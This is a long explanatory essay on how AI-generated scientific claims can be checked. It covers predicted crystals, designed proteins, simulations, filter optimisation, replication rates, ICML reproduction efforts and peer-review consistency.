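Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57 targets. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, upholding 36 of the 40 and finding the other four inconclusive, and reviewers assessed this new analysis. They narrowed the claim of novelty too, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". A copy of the paper in the PubMed Central archive still has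 an old summary line about 41 novel compounds.

The correction defends A-Lab's ability to make and recognise its targets, but it no longer supports the claim that made the project famous. The two sides still disagree about disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told Nature in 2025 that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. That seems reasonable for testing whether a robot can use a prediction to make roughly the right substance, but it is less reasonable for someone who wants a particular property. DFT calculated that property for the ordered crystal, and the disordered one may behave differently.

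### DeepMind's 380,000 crystals

In 2023 DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable, and called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined the first 250 entries in one list of the predictions and ten picked at random from the full set of 384,870. They matched all ten to structures in the main database of known inorganic crystals, usually with different elements in some positions. But ten is a small sample, and if a quarter of the predictions had no such match, a random ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

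More importantly, Cheetham and Seshadri found that many predictions depend on an unlikely ordering of atoms. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, but the two metals are so similar that they would almost certainly mix. The mixed version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. More than 18,000 other predicted compounds contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. Cheetham and Seshadri had yet to find any strikingly novel compound, though they expected the full set to contain some and thought the underlying method was sound.

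DeepMind replied that it stood by every claim in its paper and that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* It also said it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* reports that 736 of the compounds have been made independently. This is good evidence that the model can find real compounds, but we can't infer much about its success rate, because nobody has counted the predicted compounds that researchers tried and failed to make.

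Later work supports the criticism about disorder. Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on experimentally measured crystals, and it predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, accepts that many will be disordered, and told Nature that the tool's main purpose is to point researchers towards promising compounds. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 23 GNoME entries that had already failed a test of plausible structure. Rearranging similar atoms in them changed the energy by a median of 0.1 meV per atom, compared with 36 meV in ten crystals from experiments. In 18 of the 23, the energy change was too small for the predicted order to survive even at room temperature.

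The same problem arose with Microsoft's generator MatterGen. Its developers tested one of its proposals in a laboratory, but *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a reanalysis that identifies the product as a member of a known disordered family. Chemists first made that compound in 1971.

### A test of 34 predicted compounds

The clearest recent evidence comes from Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, they tried to make 34 three-element compounds that three large public databases listed on or near the convex hull. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

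The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined the results by X-ray diffraction. They compared ordered and disordered models of each target, as Leeman and colleagues had recommended.

Three compounds met the standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Five more formed ordered structures, but other chemists had already reported three of these, and the remaining two were only partly new. Ten targets formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal, though three of these may have the predicted order, because ordered and disordered models fit their X-ray patterns equally well. One target formed a different kind of mixed crystal, eleven separated into several substances, and the team could not identify what had formed in the last four.

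A failure here does not prove that nobody can make the compound, since the team tried only one method. The databases also disagree on 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one of them, with each of the 14 below the hull in one database and above it in another. Novelty was hard to check too. The team had screened out known compounds mainly by using the databases, and only in a later search did it find the papers that reported three of its products.

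Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the hull in one database, and a structure that stayed stable under its own vibrations in a simulation. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. This is encouraging because a computer can check all three criteria before any lab work. However, the team found the pattern in these same samples, so it still needs testing on new compounds.

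### Why do success rates differ so much?

Prein and colleagues used a more elaborate filter, trained on data about which known compounds people had made, to choose targets from 4.4 million predicted structures. They tried to make 24, but eight samples stuck to their crucibles too firmly to be analysed. Seven of the other 16 contained the target, and only one of those seven was completely new. The team lists Y₂MnFeO₆ among the compounds it made, although it made up only 3.3% of that sample.

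Di Gianluca and colleagues compare these results with two older studies by teams under Gautier and Narayan, which got almost opposite results:

| Study | Targets tested | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues (A-Lab, corrected) | 57 | 36 | None, according to critics |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
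| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Much of the difference comes from what each team tried to make. Gautier's team stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand well. Its purest products had energies at least 130 meV per atom below those of their competitors, about five times the typical margin for the Florida compounds that formed. With a margin that large, moderate errors in the calculation don't matter. Narayan's team looked for sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, so it had much less prior knowledge to work from.

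The number of attempts matters too. A-Lab tried 353 recipes for its 57 targets, about six for each. Only 30% of the recipes worked, but a target counted as made if any of its recipes worked.

The definition of success can matter even more. The Florida team succeeded with 3 of 34 targets, or 9%, by its own standard. A-Lab's standard accepts disordered versions and does not require the compound to be new to science. The six Florida samples with a predicted structure and the ten disordered ones would all count under that standard, so the same experiments would have a success rate of 16 of 34, or 47%.

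### Confidence scores for proteins

Designed proteins are easier to test than crystals in one respect, because a laboratory can produce and screen many at once. The aim is usually to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cancer cell. One model generates a sequence of amino acids, and another, such as AlphaFold, predicts how the protein will fold and attach to the target.

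The predictor also estimates its own accuracy. The pLDDT score, from 0 to 100, estimates how accurately it has placed each part of the protein relative to nearby parts. The ipTM score, from 0 to 1, estimates how accurately it has placed the two proteins relative to each other, but ipTM does not measure how strongly they bind. Either score can be high when the prediction is wrong, especially for proteins unlike those in the predictor's training data.

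Success rates in the laboratory vary widely. In 2025, Overath and colleagues compiled results for 3,766 designed binders for 15 targets and found that 11.6% bound. Pacesa and colleagues reported that BindCraft, a design method published the same year, had success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The company Chai Discovery, also in 2025, tested up to 20 antibodies designed by its model Chai-2 against each of 52 targets and said that 16% of the antibodies bound.

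A 16% success rate may be enough if a laboratory can test 20 designs in two weeks. If each design had an independent 16% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would include at least one binder 97% of the time. But Chai Discovery found a binder for only half of its targets, so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier ones, and a designer with a hard target can't rely on the average rate.

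Binding also doesn't show that a protein will work or be safe. The protein can attach to a receptor without blocking it, attach to healthy tissue as well, provoke an immune reaction, or break down before it reaches the right organ. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that bound its target as intended and had seemed safe in monkeys. All six became seriously ill within hours and needed intensive care for organ failure.

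A drug can work as intended in the body without helping the patient. Verubecestat, a conventional drug for Alzheimer's disease, blocked its target enzyme and sharply lowered levels of the protein fragments that many researchers blamed for the disease. In a large trial published in 2018, patients who took it declined no more slowly than those who took a placebo. No calculation of binding could have predicted this, because researchers were wrong about what lowering those fragments would do for patients.

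### Simulating a machine

For machines, engineers often know the governing equations well, and simulations can replace many physical tests. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, from validation, which establishes whether they are the right equations for the real machine. Verification in this sense is narrower than a formal proof about a program.

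Suppose an AI system designs a steel arm one metre long and 20 millimetres square, fixed at one end, with a load of 100 newtons at the other. A simulation divides the arm into small blocks and solves the equations approximately for each. With finer and finer blocks, it predicts that the tip will sink by 10.5, 12.0 and then 12.4 millimetres. An engineer can compare this with the textbook formula:

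δ = F·L³/(3·E·I)

F is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of steel (200 gigapascals) and I is a number that depends on the cross-section. The formula gives 12.5 millimetres, so the simulation is converging on the right answer, and verification has gone well.

Both the simulation and the formula assume that the wall holding the arm is perfectly rigid. If the mounting plate tilts by half a degree under the load, the tip sinks another 8.7 millimetres, for a total of 21.2. Using finer blocks in the simulation would not reveal this, so someone has to hang a weight on a real arm and measure how far the tip sinks.

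Each kind of error has caused failures. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank during a test. This was a failure of verification, because the engineers' simulation had divided a critical part too coarsely and underestimated the stress there by almost half. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000 because of a validation error. The designers' model left out how people adjust their steps on a moving bridge, which makes it sway more. Engineers measured the effect with walking crowds, then fitted dampers and tested the bridge again.

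Once engineers have validated a simulation against many similar machines, they can reasonably trust it for the next one, as aircraft designers routinely do. They have less reason to trust it as designs become less like the tested ones, and an AI system that searches for unusual designs will often produce such designs.

### Optimising against a filter

These checks can be useful even if they are imperfect. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 20 would work, and a computed filter passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 16 good candidates and 49 bad ones pass. The laboratory has 65 candidates to test instead of 1,000, and about 25% of them would work instead of 2%, but the filter has rejected four good designs.

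This calculation assumes that the generator was not trained to pass the filter. Developers are often tempted to train it that way, because computed scores arrive faster than laboratory results. But the bad designs that pass usually share a feature, such as an atomic ordering that appears stable only at absolute zero, so rewarding the generator for passing will make it produce more of them.

Suppose that after training, 2% of the designs still work, but the filter now passes half of the bad ones instead of 5%. It accepts 16 good designs and 490 bad ones, so only 3% of the accepted designs work. Judged by the filter alone, the training appears to have succeeded, because the number of designs that pass has risen from 65 to 506.

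Training against the filter can also improve the designs. If 10% of the new candidates work, 80 good ones pass along with 450 bad ones. The laboratory has five times as many good designs to find, but the share of passing designs that work is 15%, well below the original quarter. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many designs the laboratory can test.

Choosing the top scores from a large pool has a similar effect, even without training. In an early trial, Prein and colleagues picked nine crystals using a score that considered only chemical composition, and made none of them. Most were unrealistic forms of well-known compounds. A score based only on structure ranked chemically impossible compounds highly, such as AsH₄F₇. The two scores worked better together because each screened out many of the other's mistakes.

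The same thing happened in protein design when researchers adjusted sequences until AlphaFold predicted their structures with high confidence. Dauparas and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the resulting proteins were insoluble when bacteria made them. They then used a separate model, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for the same shapes, and 73 of the 96 they tested were soluble. The shapes were mostly fine, but the search had found sequences that worked better in AlphaFold than in a living cell.

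Developers can keep one filter out of training and use it only for the final selection, though it may miss some of the same errors as the others. They also need to keep testing designs in the laboratory, because the old error rates no longer apply once the generator changes. If they expect a quarter of the 506 designs to work and test 40 at random, about ten should work. If only one works, the filter is no longer reliable.

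## When has an AI-generated scientific claim been checked?

People have checked a scientific claim when they have compared it with new observations that could have shown it to be wrong. Rerunning the calculations behind the claim takes less work and is often worthwhile, but it only shows that the numbers follow from the data. How much a new test adds depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and whether the test could repeat a mistake in the original work. The same applies to claims made by people, but AI systems can produce claims much faster than anyone can test them.

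### Why can't a file certify an empirical claim?

Suppose an AI system analyses a field trial and claims that adding a bacterium to the soil raises wheat yields by 8%. It provides its code and a table of yields from 40 plots on one farm, half of them treated. In the table, the treated plots average 6.48 tonnes per hectare and the untreated plots 6.00. As with the water utility's table of lead measurements, a checker can confirm the arithmetic but not that anyone took the readings.

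Even genuine readings might be wrong, and such errors can last a long time. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, noticed that an AI model's predictions of boiling points repeatedly differed from the values in a standard reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found errors in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. A program that checked new claims against that database would have rejected some correct ones.

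The data could also be genuine but selected. If the bacterium does nothing, a trial still has a 5% chance of a positive result by the usual statistical standard. Someone who runs 20 trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one positive result, and could send only that trial's table.

Even perfect data would not be enough to check the claim, because the table covers only one farm in one season, and the claim is meant to tell a farmer what the bacterium will do in other fields next year.

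### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data. It can find programming errors, mistyped numbers and results that the published code never produced. If the system had swapped two columns of the wheat table, a careful reproduction would probably reveal it. It would not detect an invented table, because the same code gives the same answer whether the data are real or made up.

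Reanalysis means applying other defensible choices to the same data. Suppose two of the untreated plots were waterlogged and yielded 4.2 tonnes per hectare. Leaving them out raises the untreated average to 6.2 and cuts the estimated benefit of the bacterium from 8% to 4.5%. An analyst could defend either choice, so the estimated benefit depends on whether the two wet plots are included. But every reanalysis uses the same 40 plots, so none can rule out that the treated ones had better soil.

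Replication means testing the claim again with new data, here by growing more wheat. It can expose a lucky result, a trial picked for its good result, or an invented table. A new trial on another farm also tests whether the claim holds there. A failed replication can be hard to interpret, since the second farm may have different soil or the new trial may be too small. A replication can also succeed by repeating a mistake. For example, if the staff know which plots received the bacterium and harvest those more carefully, a second trial run the same way will show the same false benefit.

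### How likely is a positive result to be true?

The chance that a positive result is true depends on the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), its false-positive rate, and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They get positive results for 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true.

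If only one hypothesis in a hundred is true, the studies produce 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of positive results are true, even though the studies themselves are no worse.

It is easier to follow what a replication adds by using odds. Each positive result changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × power / false-positive rate

With these figures, each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. If one hypothesis in a hundred is true, the odds start at 1 to 99. The first positive result raises them to 16 to 99, or 14%, and one successful replication raises them to 256 to 99, or 72%. A second success raises the probability to about 98%. A failed replication after the first positive result lowers a 14% probability to about 3%, but lowers a 64% probability only to 27%, so one failure doesn't rule out a fairly plausible claim.

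The factor of 16 applies to the replication only if its errors are independent of the first study's and the false-positive rate is 5%. If researchers try five independent analyses and report any that gives a positive result, the rate rises to 23%. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses this way and one in ten is true. Even if every real effect is detected, there would be 100 true positives and about 204 false ones, so only about a third of the positive results would be true.

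Easy hypothesis generation can lower the share of tested ideas that are true, because people usually test their most promising ideas first. Suppose a laboratory's best 100 ideas include ten true ones, and an AI system adds 900 weaker ideas, none of them true. The share of true ideas falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. If the laboratory tests them all, it still finds the same 8 true effects, but it also gets about 50 false positives instead of 4 or 5.

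An AI system that ranks ideas well could help avoid this by raising the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and a laboratory can also demand stronger evidence. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, a positive result would be true 89% of the time even if only one hypothesis in a hundred is true. Geneticists who scan the whole genome for links to a disease commonly use a threshold of 5 in 100 million for this reason. A stricter threshold requires a larger study, since it would otherwise miss more of the real effects.

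### How often does human research replicate?

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications.

The newest large results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, which published its main findings in 2026. It covered papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018, with separate teams for reproduction, reanalysis and replication. Olivia Miske and colleagues tried to reproduce 600 papers but could obtain data for only about a quarter of them. Of those, about half reproduced precisely and almost three quarters at least approximately. Balazs Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts reanalyse each of 100 studies. Only about a third of the reanalyses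 gave nearly the same effect size as the original, though about three quarters led to the same conclusion. Andrew Tyner and colleagues collected new data on 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated, and the typical effect was less than half its original size.

This doesn't mean that half of the original claims were false. If 64% of positive results are true and replications have 80% power, only about 53% of the replications will succeed. The SCORE teams designed their replications to have more power than that, which suggests that fewer than 64% of the claims were true. But they planned for effects as large as the published ones, so they could still have missed real effects that were much smaller.

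An AI system that learns from the literature also learns from these papers. Even if it correctly derives a claim from a published finding, the claim can't be more reliable than the finding unless other evidence supports it.

### Reproducing papers from ICML 2026

Machine learning ought to be easier to check than psychology, because most of its experiments run on computers. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an attempt to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. AI agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded its code and data, ran the experiments where possible and compared the results.

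Only 104 of the papers had public code, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) reports that, of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. They reproduced 28 to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on which papers SAI counted.

Some of the failures clearly came from the papers themselves. One claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another reported scores from a judge model that does not appear in its code. Four papers relied on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

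But the low scores also include experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Without these, the median rises to 42–50%. The agents may also have made mistakes. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine learning papers and confirmed that one group had the necessary code, data and trained models available. The best agent reproduced only 41% of that group, 27% when it had to train the model first, and 12% when there was no code.

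Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a larger and looser experiment that summer. It invited volunteers to run coding agents on any paper accepted by ICML, and an automated judge checked the logs. The volunteers examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

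An AI agent's successful reproduction is therefore much more informative than its failure, provided someone confirms that the agent really ran the experiment. A failure is still a reason for a person to look, and it can save them a lot of work if the agent gives specific reasons. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes a system that compares a paper with its code and cites the exact lines that disagree. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the system's findings and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect. They saw only what the system had flagged, so their review doesn't show how many problems it missed.

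### Kosmos

Kosmos, Edison Scientific's AI system, analyses datasets, reads papers and writes reports in which each statement links to the code or publication behind it. Its developers asked scientists to mark 102 statements from these reports as supported or refuted (*Kosmos*, 2025). The scientists marked 79.4% as supported. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis, 82.1% for those about the literature, and only 57.9% for those that interpreted the results.

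The last figure is based on 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The developers also clarified some statements, or added information, when a scientist was unsure, and a reader of an ordinary report doesn't get that help.

Still, the pattern makes sense. A scientist can check a statement about data by repeating the analysis, and a statement about the literature by reading the paper. An interpretation is a claim about what the results mean, and it is usually what makes a report worth reading. A scientist can't settle whether it is right by following the links. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three statements about data and one interpretation, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 36% of the time.

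Even a supported statement about data has only been reproduced or reanalysed. *When AI Does Science* (2025) shows how much a demanding reanalysis can add. It tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation by comparing the genes in each with randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis linked a cell's ability to repair DNA to the activity of p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. Random genes did just as well, so the claim had no support. Another identified the gene CDO1, which stood out clearly from the random genes. The third proposed a set of 12 genes that was modestly useful for predicting outcomes, but not useful enough to count as a discovery.

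Random genes are a good comparison because the activity of thousands of genes rises and falls together in a tumour, so almost any set of them may predict something. An articulate explanation of why a particular set matters can make a generic signal look like a discovery. CDO1 would need testing on new samples before anyone used it to make decisions about patients.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

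On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI model, had discovered a system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The company called it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes over 21 hours, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

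Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published the work, but he had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. No public evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

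The announcement contains several claims that need different checks. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeating pattern, but determining what the system does requires laboratory experiments. Anthropic's scientists have run some, but they haven't established ART's function or shown that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

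If Mestre is right that the two findings are essentially the same, his work also makes it more likely that the system is real, though less so than a fresh replication would. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports him as saying that his group analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits Claude with finding. Any flaw in that experiment would affect both findings. And if Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, the second finding would partly be a copy of the first.

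More work on the enzyme can't show whether Claude found the pattern independently. An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's manuscripts. Anthropic could also repeat Claude's search with a model it trained before he uploaded them. If that model found ART, Claude probably didn't need his help, but a failure might only mean that the older model is less capable.

### Is replication the only certificate?

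A file can't certify an empirical claim, and neither can a replication, which adds evidence but doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Unlike a certificate, a replication also comes after the output and may cost more than the original study.

Repeating an experiment also doesn't remove errors that both runs share. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of particles, which removed one possible source of error, and got the same result. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable in their timing system. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same laboratory, found that neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

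Several other practices can rule out particular errors more cheaply than a replication.

#### Preregistration

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, or at least lets readers notice if they do. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted based on the plan alone. Researchers may use the second format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but selective reporting and publication probably explain much of it.

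Preregistration doesn't show that the measurements are accurate or that anyone made them. It also offers little protection when the data already exist. An AI system could run 1,000 analyses of a public dataset overnight, pick the best and register it as a plan. The plan therefore has to cover data that the system could not have seen. A public register should also list every plan, so that someone who registers 50 studies can't quietly drop 49 of them.

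#### Signed instrument data

An instrument can cryptographically sign each reading at the time of recording. As long as the signing key stays secret, anyone can later confirm that the reading came from that instrument and that nobody has changed it, which exposes invented or altered data. If the instrument also numbers its readings, a missing number shows that somebody left one out.

An instrument's signature doesn't verify anything that happened before the measurement was taken. A balance will sign the weight of wheat even if the wheat came from the wrong plot, and it will sign an incorrect weight if it is badly calibrated.

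For research done entirely on computers, a similar record can link each number in a paper to the file that produced it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and kept such a record for 1.92 million reported numbers. This would prevent a paper from reporting scores that its code never computed, but it can't show that the experiment was a fair test of the claim.

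Records of this kind matter more as AI systems write whole papers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The study also suggests that checking only the final manuscript has limits, because the manuscript may not show what the system did to produce it.

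#### Predictions of unseen results

An AI system can also make a prediction before anyone knows the answer, or while those who know it keep it secret. In CASP, a long-running competition, organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have not yet published and ask entrants to predict them. AlphaFold's results there in 2020 were convincing because the system could not have memorised the answers.

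Testing a claim by predicting results that are not yet known removes errors that come from fitting the claim to known results. It works best when the prediction would be surprising if the claim were false. "Treated plots will yield more" has about a 50% chance of being right by luck, so one success at most doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the prediction had only a 2% chance of being right by luck, a success would multiply those odds by up to 50.

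A successful prediction doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct. Yields might rise because the liquid that carries the bacterium contains nitrogen, in which case farmers could get the same benefit from ordinary fertiliser. Testing this would require treating some plots with the liquid alone. The dispute over ART also illustrates how hard it can be to establish that an AI system hasn't seen a result, because its training data may include drafts and conversations that never reached a journal.

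### What about claims that nobody can repeat?

Researchers can test a claim about an event that happened only once, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, by looking for traces that the claim predicts but nobody has yet found. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth about 66 million years ago, because a thin layer of clay contained an unusual amount of iridium, a metal more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. If they were right, rocks of the same age around the world should also be rich in iridium, and there might be a very large crater. Researchers found both, and identified the crater in Mexico in the early 1990s. This is replication in a broad sense, since the evidence at each new site could have contradicted the claim.

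An AI system that makes a claim about a historical event could also list the documents or remains that should exist if the claim is true, especially any that would be unlikely to exist if it were false. Historians could then look for them. This test is less useful when few records survive or when the system has already read them all.

Claims about what caused a single event are even harder to check. Suppose an AI system concludes that a bank failed because of a rumour. Investigators can confirm that the rumour spread before customers withdrew their money, but they cannot observe whether the bank would have survived without it. They can compare the bank with similar ones, but no two are identical, and careful experts may still disagree.

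### The cost of replication

Suppose a field trial costs $50,000, and researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true. Replicating every positive result would take about 57 trials and cost almost $2.9 million. On average, the replications would confirm between six and seven true effects, at about $450,000 each. If the researchers had tested only the 100 best hypotheses, including the same ten true ones, they would have confirmed just as many true effects for about $98,000 each. Even if the other 900 hypotheses cost almost nothing to generate, they added more than $2 million in replication costs.

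Even repeating work on a computer can be expensive. SAI estimated that fully rerunning an ICML oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at public cloud prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 of 105 papers and approach $2.2 million for one. By comparison, Hugging Face offered the first 750 applicants to its challenge $20 each in computing credit, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026).

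AI can make some checks faster. In a small randomised experiment reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people who worked with AI agents reproduced results about twice as fast as people who worked alone. But faster analysis doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for wheat to grow. Practical obstacles can also prevent laboratory checks. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its final results in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50 experiments. The papers often left out details that the team needed, and some of the original authors didn't help.

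Researchers can save money by reproducing the calculation first, which avoids running a field trial on a result that depends on a programming error. They can then try other defensible analyses and replicate the claims that survive, beginning with those that people intend to act on. A company that wants to sell the bacterium could supply farmers with enough for most of a field and ask them to leave randomly chosen strips untreated. Comparing the treated and untreated areas in the first season of sales would then serve as a replication in the fields where the claim has to hold.

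## Who can check a research judgment?

Usually only other experts can check a research judgment, and they often disagree. Research judgments include which approach is promising, whether an argument is convincing, and when to abandon a project. A field trial can show whether a soil bacterium raises wheat yields, but experts have to judge whether studying the bacterium was worth a year's work.

Many of these judgments are never tested, even later. A laboratory that studies the bacterium instead of a drought-resistant wheat never learns what the wheat project would have found. The result of the project it did choose is only weak evidence of whether it chose well. If a project has a 20% chance of a result worth ten times its cost, starting it is a good decision even though it will probably fail. Someone could assess a researcher's choices over many projects, but the value of a discovery may not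 be clear for decades. Journals, funders and conferences therefore ask experts for their judgment.

### How often do reviewers agree?

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers by sending the same papers to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In a larger test in 2021, the organisers duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, who didn't know about the experiment (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

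Of 882 papers assigned to two committees, 203 (23%) were accepted by only one. Most of the other 77% were papers that both committees rejected or that were withdrawn, so that figure overstates how well the committees agreed on which papers to accept. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If the committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

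The organisers later asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they sided with the other one. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. More careful reading would help catch such faults, but it wouldn't resolve differences of taste.

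Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in the 2014 scores came from personal opinion. They treated the score that reviewer j gave paper i as a sum of three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Organisers can correct for generosity by comparing a reviewer's scores across papers. After Cortes and Lawrence made this correction, fᵢ and εᵢⱼ each explained about half of the remaining variation in scores.

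Even perfect agreement would not show that the reviewers were right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree with each other and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked at a measure closer to correctness, the number of citations each paper had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations partly measure popularity.

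### What happens when people carry out the ideas?

A judgment that a research idea is promising can be tested if someone is willing to carry out the idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded, had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

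Expert reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall rating of 5.4 out of 10 and the humans' ideas 4.6 before anyone tried them. Afterwards, the AI's ideas averaged 3.4 and the humans' 4.0. The ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly further. The study shows that experts had been too optimistic about the AI's ideas, but it doesn't establish that the humans' ideas were better, because the final difference could be due to chance.

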